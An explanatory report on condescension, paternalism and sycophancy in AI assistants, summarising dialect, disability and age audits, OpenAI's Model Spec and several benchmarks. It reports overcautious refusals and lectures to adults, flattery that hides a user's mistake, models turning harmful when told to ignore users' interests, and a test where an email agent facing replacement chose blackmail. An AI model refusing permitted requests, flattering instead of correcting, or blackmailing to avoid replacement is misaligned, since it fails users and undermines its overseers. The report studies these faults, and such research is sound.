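Dialects raise a further difficulty, because their speakers are not making mistakes. A Jamaican user might like an assistant to reply in Jamaican English, or might find the reply as embarrassing as a tourist's imitation. The best way to find out is to ask Jamaicans.

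### Replies to ten kinds of English

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten varieties of English: Standard American, Standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. They had the model respond to everyday letters, text messages and social media posts written in each variety. Native speakers then rated the replies to their own variety on five-point scales for nine qualities, including condescension, stereotyping and respect. They rated 879 replies in all, some of them from versions of the test in which the models had to imitate the writer.

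Speakers of the eight less prestigious varieties rated GPT-3.5's ordinary replies as 15% more condescending, 25% more demeaning and 19% more stereotyping than speakers of the two standard varieties did. If these percentages compare average ratings, a 15% gap could be the difference between 2.0 and 2.3 on the five-point scale. Each of the eight groups saw more condescension than either standard group, and Jamaican and Singaporean speakers saw the most.

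The same speakers also rated the replies as about 10% more respectful. The researchers suggest that people may associate standard English with respect. A reply can be polite and still talk down to someone, as when a shop assistant calls a customer "madam" and then explains very slowly how a card reader works.

Mimicry can't explain these ratings, because GPT-3.5's ordinary replies kept only 2% to 16% of the distinctive features of the other eight varieties, compared with 78% for American English. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to match the writer's style, ratings for stereotyping rose by 9% and ratings for comprehension fell by 6%, but ratings for condescension did not change significantly.

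The speakers' comments were mixed. One Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT responded "like people like me", while another felt a bit stereotyped. A Singaporean called the exaggerated Singlish in one reply "slightly cringeworthy". An African American speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing African American English.

The researchers tested GPT-4 only when it was imitating the writer. Speakers found it warmer than GPT-3.5 and better at understanding them, but they also rated it 18% higher for stereotyping. The two models did not differ significantly in condescension.

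The messages differed in content as well as dialect, so this was not a strict paired audit. The American and British texts were Reddit posts, the Nigerian ones were letters and the Singaporean ones were text messages. Different people also rated each variety, and Singaporeans may judge condescension more strictly than Americans. The comments and the consistency across eight varieties suggest that the gap is real, but its size is uncertain.

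A stricter method, the matched-guise test, presents the same content in different dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a version in which all ten models made less favourable housing-related judgments about speakers of African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than about speakers of Standard American English. This is better evidence that dialect alone can make a model judge a person less favourably, but it doesn't show that the models would also speak to that person differently.

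### Praise for disabled job applicants

A paired audit can also vary the person a model writes about. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six language models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) write conversations between two hiring managers about a job applicant. The applicant's age and experience stayed the same, but the profile could add that the person was blind, was autistic or had cerebral palsy, and could also give a gender, nationality or caste. Each model wrote five conversations for every combination of 47 profiles and two jobs, for a total of 2,820 across the six models.

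The researchers checked each conversation for eight harms. Some are open doubts about the applicant, such as whether a blind teacher could manage a classroom. Others sound like praise or encouragement:

| Harm | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspiration porn | Admiring someone mainly for their identity or hardship | The applicant's background "could be inspiring for students" (GPT-4.1) |
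| Superhumanisation | Crediting someone with extraordinary gifts because of their identity | An autistic applicant may be "someone who writes bug-free code" (Gemini 2.5) |
| Tokenism | Valuing someone mainly for an employer's diversity goals | Hiring the applicant would "significantly enhance our company's diversity and inclusion" (Gemini 2.5) |
| Technoableism | Treating technology as what makes up for a disability | Disabled people can be as productive as anyone else "with the right tools" (GPT-4.1) |

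All of these leave out what the applicant has done. A teacher with ten years' experience might reasonably want the managers to discuss her lessons. An autistic programmer hired for flawless code may be in trouble after his first ordinary bug.

At least one of the eight harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled applicants, compared with 43.3% when the profile mentioned no identity. Tokenism, inspiration porn and worries about other people's prejudice appeared 40 to 58 times as often for disabled applicants. Inspiration porn, superhumanisation and tokenism, the three harms that can apply to any marginalised identity, were even more common when the applicant was also a woman or a Dalit (a member of a caste that others have long confined to stigmatised work). Perspective and three other moderation tools gave the conversations scores close to zero.

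The 99.7% figure should be treated with some caution. GPT-5 applied most of the labels, and it matched the researchers' labels well for tokenism (a macro-F1 of 0.97) but less well for some other harms (about 0.75). The definitions are also broad, and one sentence in a long conversation is enough to meet one. The researchers' examples include a manager asking whether a blind developer could use a screen reader to write code. That would be insulting if the managers decided the answer without him, but an employer might properly ask him which software he prefers.

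The labels also seem to catch some fairly ordinary talk about job applicants, since the rate was 43.3% even for applicants with no stated disability. A fairer comparison would have given the control applicant an irrelevant trait, such as being left-handed or coming from a small town. The models had little to discuss besides the disability, and they might have made silly remarks about left-handed people too. That could explain some of the remarks about disability, but hardly the claim that an applicant would help meet a diversity quota.

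The applicants would never read these conversations, so they could be humiliated without feeling humiliated. The audit also doesn't show how the same models would address a disabled person who asked for help with a job application. The models might praise her courage without mentioning her qualifications, but somebody would have to test that.

### Older users

No published paired audit appears to measure whether assistants are more condescending to older users. The closest evidence comes from *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias*, in which Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026) interviewed ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Jasper and Perplexity about fictional users. The chatbots often declined to guess a user's gender but readily guessed ages. They offered younger users tips and creative ideas, and older users assistance, simplification and health guidance. These interviews show what the chatbots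 associate with age, but an assistant that describes older people as needing simple explanations may still give an actual older user a normal one.

In *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI's GPT 4o model*, GPT-4o similarly described people over sixty as warmer than younger people but less competent and less assertive. Zhang, Ren and Song (2024), in *Age-Related Value Orientations in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested six models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2. The models showed less hostile ageism than people did, but about as much benevolent ageism, which treats older people as dear and in need of help. "Good girl, we ate all our dinner!" comes from benevolent ageism, so a developer who removed only the hostile kind would not solve the judge's problem.

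### What has changed in newer models

One audit does include an older user and models from 2026. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 about quitting smoking. The questions came from twelve invented users, aged 16, 21, 40 or 68, who claimed different amounts of medical knowledge. One was a retired postal worker whose grandchildren wanted him to quit. A program counted how many of seven kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms or nicotine replacement, appeared in each reply.

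The models generally gave retired users about as many facts as middle-aged ones. GPT-5.5, for instance, mentioned prescription medicines in 88% of its replies to each group. Five of the six models gave fewer facts to self-described experts than to novices. Claude Sonnet's replies averaged 4.17 kinds of fact for novices and 2.74 for experts, perhaps because a lung specialist would already know the basics.

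So these models did not withhold facts from people who claimed no expertise, which is encouraging after the results for Claude 3 Opus. But none of the users wrote in broken English or described a lack of schooling. The program that counted the facts also could not detect condescension, so the postal worker might have received all seven kinds of fact in a patronizing tone.

Newer models also seem less likely to copy a user's mistakes. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models writing tasks in more and less fluent English. The models rarely repeated spelling or grammar errors, though their replies tended to reflect the prompt's organisation and vocabulary. Less fluent prompts also got somewhat worse replies. Each one-point drop in fluency on a four-point scale went with a drop in quality of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, depending on the aspect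 of fluency. So a current open-weight model would probably not answer Alexei in mock Russian English, but it might write him a slightly worse letter.

Refusals have become rare in some settings. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages; GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. The study did not vary the user, but a model that almost never refuses can rarely refuse condescendingly. It can still be condescending when it answers. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit of career advice, found no refusals for any of eight identity groups, but the tone and framing of the advice differed between groups.

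Developers have published rules against condescension since Claude 3 Opus came out, and their newer models may well follow them. Researchers could easily check this with the biographies of Alexei and Jimmy and the original questions, which are all public. They would need to label the tone of every reply, not just the refusals.

Tone labels can miss condescension when a reply also sounds supportive. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that labels replies. One label is for help that "assumes low competence" and another is "supportive and empathetic", but the model must choose exactly one for each reply. If an assistant told the retired judge that she had asked a super question and shouldn't worry about the legal bits, both labels would fit, and the model could record the reply as supportive.

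## When does an assistant's caution become paternalism, and how is it tested?

An assistant can also treat users as less able than they are by being too careful with them. Suppose an adult asks about something that is legal and risky only to himself. An assistant that refuses to discuss it, or lectures him, is being paternalistic. A useful warning is not paternalistic, because it helps him decide and leaves the decision to him. Developers have written rules to separate the two, but the broadest tests of how assistants treat people are better at detecting careless replies than overcautious ones.

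### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, with examples of good and bad replies. Anthropic also trains its Claude models against a document of principles, which it calls a constitution (*SpecEval*, 2025). Under the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, models should avoid "condescending, patronizing, dismissive, or judgmental language". In its example, a user says that Massachusetts is her favourite state. A model breaks the rule if it replies that Massachusetts is technically a commonwealth, because she didn't ask and calling it a state does her no harm.

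Several other OpenAI rules address the same fault. If a student wants help with algebra while a television is on, the assistant should help with the algebra without advising the student to turn the television off. OpenAI also discourages excessive hedging, repeated apologies and reminders that the model is an AI, partly because users may find them condescending.

Refusals get the closest attention. When a user asks for a graphic sex scene, OpenAI accepts "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content" but rejects "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that", because the second reply implies something about the person who asked, while the first is only about what the assistant can do. Models should also answer harmless questions that sound alarming. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and gives no sign of planning to build one, the model should calculate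 it without asking what they intend. Claude 3 Opus did the opposite when a Russian user asked it a school science question about bombs.

A model can also lecture while appearing to help. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The preferred reply starts on the plan, while the rejected one first lists ethical questions for the user to consider. Those questions imply that the user hasn't heard that smoking is bad for people, when he presumably has, though some people will think a tobacco company deserves them.

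OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody outside the company can override the most serious ones, such as the ban on helping to build weapons. Users and companies that build on the models can explicitly override others. Even hints from the context can override the lowest rank, called guidelines. OpenAI makes as many rules as possible guidelines to avoid being paternalistic, including the rule against condescension.

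This ranking suits a user who asks for a strict Latin teacher, since she wants the corrections that would annoy the fan of Massachusetts. It protects people less well when somebody else gives the instructions. A care home could tell its chatbot to talk to residents like a cheerful nursery teacher, and the retired judge couldn't see that instruction.

### A fast in a cabin

Suppose Dan, the care worker from Elm Court, is a healthy forty-year-old who plans to spend three days alone in a cabin, drinking only water. He asks an assistant what the risks are.

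The assistant could reply, "Sorry, I can't help with that." Dan learns nothing and may well go anyway. The refusal keeps information from a competent adult because of what he might do with it, and it doesn't make him safer.

A longer reply might be, "I understand the appeal of fasting, but your body deserves kindness. Have you asked yourself why you feel the need to do this? Please talk to a doctor, a dietitian and someone you trust before you decide anything." This is polite, and parts of it would be good advice for somebody, but Dan asked about risks and it includes none. It also implies that he hasn't thought about his reasons, which makes it condescending as well as paternalistic.

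Or the assistant could answer him:

> The main risks are dehydration, fainting from low blood pressure, and an imbalance of salts in your blood. It's much more dangerous if you have diabetes, an eating disorder, or heart or kidney disease, or take medicine for blood pressure or blood sugar. Because you'll be alone, nobody will find you if you faint, so I suggest asking a friend to phone every morning and evening.

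The last sentence is the one relevant warning. It depends on something Dan mentioned, it may not have occurred to him, and he can act on it without giving up his plan, so he keeps what Perske called the dignity of risk. If he says a friend will be phoning and the assistant repeats the warning in its next three replies, the warning becomes nagging.

OpenAI draws similar lines in its own examples. In one, a user chopping vegetables on a video call asks if he is doing it correctly, but his grip on the knife is loose. The model should tell him his grip is loose and suggest a video on knife handling. It should not exclaim that he is going to hurt himself, which doesn't tell him what to do, or merely recommend professional guidance. In another example, a user walks away from a lit stove. The model should say nothing until the pan gives off dark smoke.

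One of the examples seems too timid. A user reports a strong smell of gas in the kitchen, and OpenAI prefers the reply that she "might consider leaving the area immediately". A neighbour would tell her to get out. Nobody wants to stay in a kitchen full of gas, so a blunt instruction wouldn't override her choice, and the polite phrasing could delay her.

Steering is easier to justify when a user's choice may be the result of illness. If Dan wrote that he hated his body and wanted to hide the fast from his family, the third reply would be a mistake. In a similar OpenAI example, a user who hates being fat asks how to starve without others noticing. In the preferred reply, the assistant takes the distress seriously, explains that starvation is unhealthy and offers to look for alternatives. Age matters too. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced extra principles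 for users aged 13 to 17. An adult might reasonably resent these if an assistant mistook him for a teenager.

An assistant sees only text and cannot know which Dan it is talking to, but that uncertainty doesn't favour the refusal or the lecture. Suppose 1,000 people ask Dan's original question and 30 of them have a condition that makes fasting dangerous. A refusal denies 970 people an answer they could safely use and leaves the other 30 unaware of their danger. The direct answer warns all 30 and adds one sentence for everyone else to read. A question about how to hide a fast is different, because far more of the people asking would be ill and the answer itself would help them harm themselves.

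### Insults on request

OpenAI also describes a user who introduces himself as a short, balding computer science professor and asks the model to roast him. The preferred reply includes the joke that his hairline is "receding faster than a calculus student's will to live", and OpenAI treats a refusal as the wrong answer. Its 2026 article explains that a request like this should generally outrank the default rule against abuse.

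Because the professor has consented to a roast, the insult has a different public meaning, in Etinson's sense, from an insult in a meeting. He starts the roast, chooses the subjects, can end it whenever he likes and can insult the assistant back. The roast doesn't put him beneath anyone, but a refusal by the assistant would treat him as unable to cope with a joke he had asked for.

Consent has to come from the person being insulted. When a user complains that a colleague types slowly, OpenAI rejects a reply that mocks the colleague, who isn't there and hasn't consented. The model must also refuse when a user wants new taunts for a gay boy at school. But the written rule against abuse makes an exception for explicit instructions without requiring them to come from the person insulted, and both companies and users can override rules of that rank. A clearer rule would distinguish an app that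 advertises a rude chatbot, whose customers consented by choosing it for the rudeness, from a bank that quietly told its assistant to mock customers with overdrafts, who would not have consented.

OpenAI bans content that demeans people for protected characteristics such as race, religion or disability, and users can't override that ban, even for jokes about themselves. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair wants jokes about it for her fortieth birthday speech. A cautious model might refuse her request even though it granted the professor's. It would have some reason to, since it can't check that she uses a wheelchair and anyone could post the jokes elsewhere. But many disabled people would object to software deciding what they may laugh at. An affectionate joke about parking need not demean anyone, so a model that applied the rule according to its purpose could still help her.

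Consent can also be doubtful. A man who has just described losing his job might write at three in the morning, "Go on, tell me how pathetic I am." This resembles the professor's request, but the man may be asking for confirmation of what he already believes about himself. A decent friend would hold off on the jokes and probably ask how things were going, and the assistant could do the same.

### How OpenAI tests its own rules

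OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow these rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the company's test of how well they follow them. The test contains 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points, each with a note on what would count as following the rule. GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

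| Model | Replies that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Readers can learn very little about condescension from these totals. The test has 596 conversations for 225 points, an average of between two and three per point. If three conversations tested the rule against condescension, a model that failed all of them would lose only half a percentage point. Guo and Wolfe call the test a "low-resolution view" and advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. They also expect some of the improvement to come from testing older models against rules OpenAI wrote after training them.

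The conversations are simple and everyday, which helps here because needless caution mostly spoils ordinary requests, and a test made up entirely of emergencies would miss it. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a test developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, notes that most earlier evaluations in the field focused on emergencies. An assistant that sends every user to a crisis line would do well on those evaluations but would exasperate someone who has had a bad week at work.

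Bare refusals are becoming rarer. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to answer as fully as they safely can. A test that counts only refusals will therefore miss more and more paternalism, because a lecture counts as an answer.

### Turning a model against its users

HumaneBench, an outside test released in November 2025, includes dignity among its criteria. Its maker, Building Humane Technology, is a public benefit corporation that promotes technology designed for people's wellbeing. Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, lists its eight principles, which include enabling meaningful choices, respecting users' attention, and protecting dignity and safety. The test's 800 scenarios include a teenager who wonders about skipping meals to lose weight and a person in a toxic relationship who asks if she is overreacting.

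The developers tested each model on the scenarios three times: with no special instructions, with instructions to put the humane principles first, and with instructions to ignore them. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that they scored replies from −1 to 1. All the models behaved acceptably without special instructions and improved by an average of 16% when told to follow the principles. When told to ignore them, 10 of the 15 models became harmful, while GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still behaved acceptably.

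Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?*, an announcement for an online event, gives different figures, with 71% of 14 models becoming harmful and three holding up. Ten models failed in both versions, since ten is 71% of 14 and 67% of 15. The organisation most likely added one model that held up, raising the number of successes from three to four, so 15 is the right figure for the fuller results. In both versions, one model falls into neither group and presumably got worse without becoming harmful.

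The 67% is the share of models that obeyed an instruction to disregard their users' interests, not the rate at which assistants mistreat people in normal use. Rumage explains that the researchers meant the instruction to simulate how a user's own language might steer a model, for instance by expressing loneliness. But an explicit order is a poor imitation of a lonely user and a much better one of a company that wants its chatbot to keep people talking. It also resembles the case of the bank with the sneering assistant, because the person who gives the order isn't the one who suffers from it.

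The headline result also combines all eight principles, so it can't show how well any model protected dignity. Even a separate score would be hard to interpret, because one principle covers both dignity and safety. If an assistant refused to tell Dan about fasting, one reviewer might credit it for keeping him safe, while another might mark it down for treating him like a child.

Several of the scenarios would make good tests of paternalism if the reviewers looked for it. In one that ForkLog describes, a college student plans to stay up all night before an exam. A reply would help her if it explained what a sleepless night does to memory and suggested which chapters to revise first. A reply that told her to value herself more than her grades might score well on long-term wellbeing, but many students would find it insufferable.

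### How ImpactBench measures agency

ImpactBench covers more behaviour and newer models. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The project launched in October 2026, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Reading the Label on AI* (2026). It uses 809 measures, each for one good or bad thing an assistant might do, such as making value judgments on the user's behalf. For every measure, a language model plays a user in six situations, three as a teenager and three as an adult, and pushes the assistant towards the fault. Another model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

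In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found that assistants showed the good behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the bad behaviour in 53.1%. In the category for agency and purpose, the figures were 56.0% and 43.9%. Assistants often gave a recommendation where the researchers thought the user should be doing the reasoning. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding bad behaviour and 15.9 for showing good behaviour.

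In emotional conversations, assistants avoided pet names and terms of endearment only 13.3% of the time. Pet names are one of the usual signs of elderspeak, although the simulated users here were teenagers and adults of various ages. The figure probably comes from a single measure, which would mean 60 conversations (six for each of the ten models), eight of them free of endearments. The simulated users were trying to draw out the behaviour, so the figure doesn't mean an assistant would call the judge "sweetheart" in seven replies out of eight. MIT Media Lab says all its scores describe behaviour under pressure, not how often it happens in ordinary use.

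It is debatable whether these measures capture respect. In one conversation, a user was deciding whether to take a job. The assistant first offered a balanced way to think about it, then said to turn the job down when the user pressed for a definite answer. MIT Media Lab presents this as a failure that emerged gradually. OpenAI would probably agree, since it wants its assistant to tell a user who asks whether to leave her boyfriend that only she can decide. But someone who asks for an opinion three times and keeps hearing that the choice is hers may feel that the assistant doesn't trust her with an opinion. A friend might give her one that she is still free to ignore, such as "From what you've told me, I'd turn it down, mainly because of the commute, but I don't know how badly you need the money."

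In the physical health category, assistants did 72.9% of the good things but avoided only 34.9% of the bad ones, largely because they offered diagnoses and recommended medicines without involving a clinician. This is evidence that 2026 models have too little caution. It doesn't show that they have stopped being paternalistic, because a model that refused every medical question would score 100% for avoiding bad things. MIT Media Lab sensibly reports the two scores separately, and such a model would score badly for doing good things.

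Experts also disagree about some of these judgments. The majority of an outside panel agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases the panel reviewed, but chance-corrected agreement among the panel's members ranged from 0.121 to 0.538, depending on the measure. MIT Media Lab is still reviewing several definitions.

### Flattery

An assistant that never lectures can make the opposite mistake and praise work it should correct. Suppose the judge drafts a letter arguing that a clause in her care contract is void, relying on a law that Parliament repealed after she retired. The assistant replies, "What a powerful argument! Your experience really shines through." She is pleased and sends the letter. A week later the home's solicitor points out the mistake in front of her daughter.

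Any of her former colleagues would have told her about the repeal, but the assistant praised her instead, as if she couldn't bear to be corrected or her argument didn't matter enough to check. This is similar to what was wrong with "Good girl, we ate all our dinner!", though it may be harder for her to notice because she is proud of what the assistant praised. Her standing had already fallen by the time she felt humiliated a week later.

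Researchers call the habit of agreeing with users and praising them sycophancy. OpenAI tells its models to act as "a firm sounding board" rather than just hand out praise. In its example, a user asks for an opinion on his haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. The preferred reply praises the poem's specific details and mentions that it doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The rejected reply offers much the same praise but doesn't mention the syllables. Mentioning them is honest and still leaves the poet free to keep his poem as it is.

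The same objection applies to comforting lies. If a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, the model should not say it is sure she will. Nobody can know that, and he may plan his apology around the assurance. OpenAI rules out even white lies unless someone has explicitly asked for them.

That exception makes flattery a little like the insults at a roast, because the person has asked for it. A singer who writes, "I'm on stage in ten minutes, just tell me I'll be great," knows what she is getting, so the praise doesn't mislead her, and an analysis of her breathing technique would be unkind. The judge wanted to win her argument and hadn't asked for flattery.

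Agreement can even turn into paternalism. In *Who's in Charge?*, an AI at first deferred to users by confirming their accounts of abusive spouses. When the users had second thoughts, it defended their earlier opinion against their later one.

Users' ratings are a weak safeguard because people tend to like praise. The judge would probably have given the reply about her letter five stars, so she would need to rate it again after hearing from the solicitor. Some good warnings also need a second rating, because they annoy people at first and prove useful a few days later.

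### Why one score for respect is misleading

Suppose a developer tests respect with 100 conversations. In 50 of them, an adult like Dan has made a reasonable but risky choice and wants help with it. In the other 50, someone like the judge has made a mistake that matters and needs to hear about it. The developer tests two assistants, one that objects to everything and one that agrees with everything.

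| | Reasonable choices respected | Mistakes pointed out | Score for respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scold | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| The flatterer | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |

The two assistants get the same score, though almost everyone would find one more annoying than the other. If users complained about the assistant that scolds, the developer might train it to be warmer and turn it into the one that flatters. The score would stay the same and Dan would be happier, but the judge would now send her letter with the mistake in it.

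The score also depends on the mix of conversations. If 80 of the 100 involved mistakes, the scold would score 80% and the flatterer 20%, so the choice of scenarios would determine which fault looked worse. A test made mostly of people in danger would also favour the scold. A test can avoid this by reporting separately how often the assistant helped with a reasonable choice without moralising and how often it told someone about a mistake that mattered. Reviewers would still have to agree on which choices are reasonable, and they may well disagree about Dan's cabin.

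## Can a model catch its own condescension?

Tests of respect often use language models as graders, and some of these grade replies from their own developer's models. Developers also train models on the models' own criticisms of their replies. Both practices work only if a model can recognise condescension in text that it or a related model has written. No published study appears to have tested this directly. Research on related abilities suggests that language models judge supportive replies fairly well, but judge dismissive replies and their own writing less reliably.

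### Judging, revising and writing

Suppose the retired judge asks an assistant whether a clause in her care contract lets the home raise her fees. It replies:

> What a super question! Don't worry, the legal bits confuse everyone. Basically, the home can put your fees up, so why not ask your daughter to take a look?

An assistant could have any of three abilities. It might correctly judge whether a reply it wrote is condescending when asked. It might revise a condescending reply well when asked for a more respectful version. Or it might avoid writing condescending replies at all.

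Judging is probably the easiest, because the assistant is told which fault to look for and can examine the whole reply. When it answers a question about fees, it writes the text piece by piece, and nothing prompts it to consider tone. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, almost always judged correctly whether a group chat contained stigma, but often expressed stigma in its own replies.

Models also overlook ordinary mistakes in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how often models corrected an error in a user's message with how often they corrected the same error in their own answer. Across fourteen open models, the "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Roughly, a model that could correct 100 errors in a user's message would correct only about 35 of the same errors in its own answer. Adding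 the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could usually find the error but hadn't checked for it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the blind spot was 41.4%.

These were not errors of tone. Prompting a model with "Wait" might make it recheck a sum, but would do little to spare the retired judge its condescension if the model treated "What a super question!" as good manners.

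A model needs a draft and a request to improve it before it can revise. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) describes using language models to edit clinicians' replies for empathy. But a model can follow such a request and make the reply worse. If asked to be more respectful to the retired judge, it might thank her for trusting it with such a thoughtful question and still refer her to her daughter.

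Asking a model in general terms whether it talks down to people doesn't reliably show whether it does. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits such as refusing too much and adding disclaimers, then had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the people's ratings was only 0.09. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

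### Training a model on its own criticism

In 2022, Anthropic researchers introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises its own replies using written principles. The following year, the company asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the 75 resulting principles, one of which is to choose the response that "most clearly treats humans with respect and dignity".

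One cycle of training with that principle might go like this:

1. The model drafts the "super question" reply.
2. A prompt asks it to criticise the draft using the principle. It writes that the draft praises an adult for asking an ordinary question, assumes the law confuses her, and sends her to her daughter without explaining the clause.
3. The model rewrites the reply: "Yes. Clause 9 lets the home raise your fees once a year with 28 days' notice. It sets no upper limit, so you may want to ask for one before you sign."
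4. Developers train the model to give the rewritten reply when it sees the original question, without the criticism or the principle.

The last step is meant to turn the model's ability to judge and revise replies into a habit of writing good ones. In another version of the method, the model chooses which of two replies better fits the principle. Developers use many such choices to train a scoring model, then train the assistant to write replies that score highly.

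The result depends on the criticism in the second step. If the model wrote that the draft was warm and reassuring, it would leave the draft alone, and training would make similar replies more likely.

Other principles could encourage that mistake. One on the public list is to choose the "most friendly" response, and one of Anthropic's own 58 principles is to choose the response that would be least objectionable if shared with children. Another is to avoid sounding "excessively condescending", which seems to allow a moderate amount. The most useful principle for the retired judge may be one that doesn't mention respect. It is to choose the response that makes the fewest assumptions about the user that the conversation doesn't support. A model could apply it by checking whether she had said anything about being confused or needing her daughter's help.

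Training of this kind can change behaviour substantially. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen 3.6-27B a document of principles adapted mainly from Claude's constitution and had it write ethical dilemmas and marking criteria, answer the dilemmas and grade its answers. In separate tests where an email agent faced replacement, the share of runs with unethical actions such as blackmail fell from 79.1% to 3.8%.

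The study did not test for condescension, but one result is relevant. When the model graded its answers only against the general document, it became more likely to carry out harmful requests, and its score for this rose from 22.6 to 26.7. When it also used specific criteria for each dilemma, the score fell to 14.9. A model might similarly learn more from checking whether a reply explains the clause than from checking whether it respects her dignity.

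### How *SpecEval* checks the rules

*SpecEval*, a paper by researchers at Stanford and Virginia Tech, tests whether models follow their developers' published rules. It covers 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 16 models from six developers, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

GPT-4.1 turned each rule into test prompts. For OpenAI's rule that a model should be "rationally optimistic", one scenario was a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts for each scenario, answered them, graded its answers from 1 to 5, and used the grades to look for more revealing scenarios. The researchers kept 20 prompts per rule, 2,360 in total, chosen to draw out both good and bad answers, and checked a small sample by hand.

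All 16 models then answered the prompts. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each decided whether every answer followed the rule, with examples of good and bad answers to guide them. The main result covers only cases where a developer's model judged that developer's own models against its own rules:

| Developer | Rules | Prompts | Share of answers that followed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
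| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 64% |

This is a minimal test, since a company's models should at least pass evaluation by the company's own judge. The individual scores mean more than the ranking because each developer's models faced different rules. The rules for Google's models came from Sparrow, a research chatbot described in 2022, so Google may never have trained Gemini to follow them.

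OpenAI's rule against condescension was one of the 118, but the researchers do not report its result in the text. With 20 prompts, a figure for one model would be rough anyway. If a model passed 16 of them, its true pass rate could easily be from about 60% to 95%.

The closest result they discuss is for OpenAI's rule that refusals should be brief and never preachy. GPT models did well and most others did badly. Asked for a phishing message to a named man, GPT-4.1 refused in one sentence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed what was wrong with the request, and Gemini called it "dangerous and unethical". All three LLM judges ruled that Claude's and Gemini's replies broke the rule. But the rule penalises length as well as preaching, and telling a would-be fraudster that fraud is wrong hardly treats him as inferior.

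The judges could also be too literal. One prompt described an unconscious swimmer and asked for CPR instructions. OpenAI's rule on emergencies recommended a disclaimer and general advice, so the judges failed models that explained how to do CPR. The only bad example for the condescension rule is the reply that corrects someone for calling Massachusetts a state, so a literal judge might look for pedantic corrections and pass "What a super question!"

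The researchers compared the LLM judges with three paid human raters on 60 answers. Agreement (kappa) between pairs of humans was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02, and between a human and an LLM judge it ranged from −0.09 to 0.34. The researchers point out that most answers followed the rules, which lowers kappa. As they note, the LLM judges did agree with each human at least as well as the other humans did, but the humans barely agreed with each other, so this is weak evidence that the judges were right.

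### How well do LLM judges rate tone?

The best evidence comes from research on empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated 200 conversations on 21 qualities. In each conversation, one person described a problem and another tried to help. The median agreement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts was 0.60, compared with 0.58 among the experts themselves, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

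The quality closest to condescension was how far the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. Gemini's agreement with the experts on this fell to 0.17, its lowest on any of the 21 qualities. The experts agreed with each other at between 0.35 and 0.51, so they were noticing something that Gemini mostly missed. This result rests on only 50 conversations, but it suggests that a good judge of empathy may still fail to detect a put-down.

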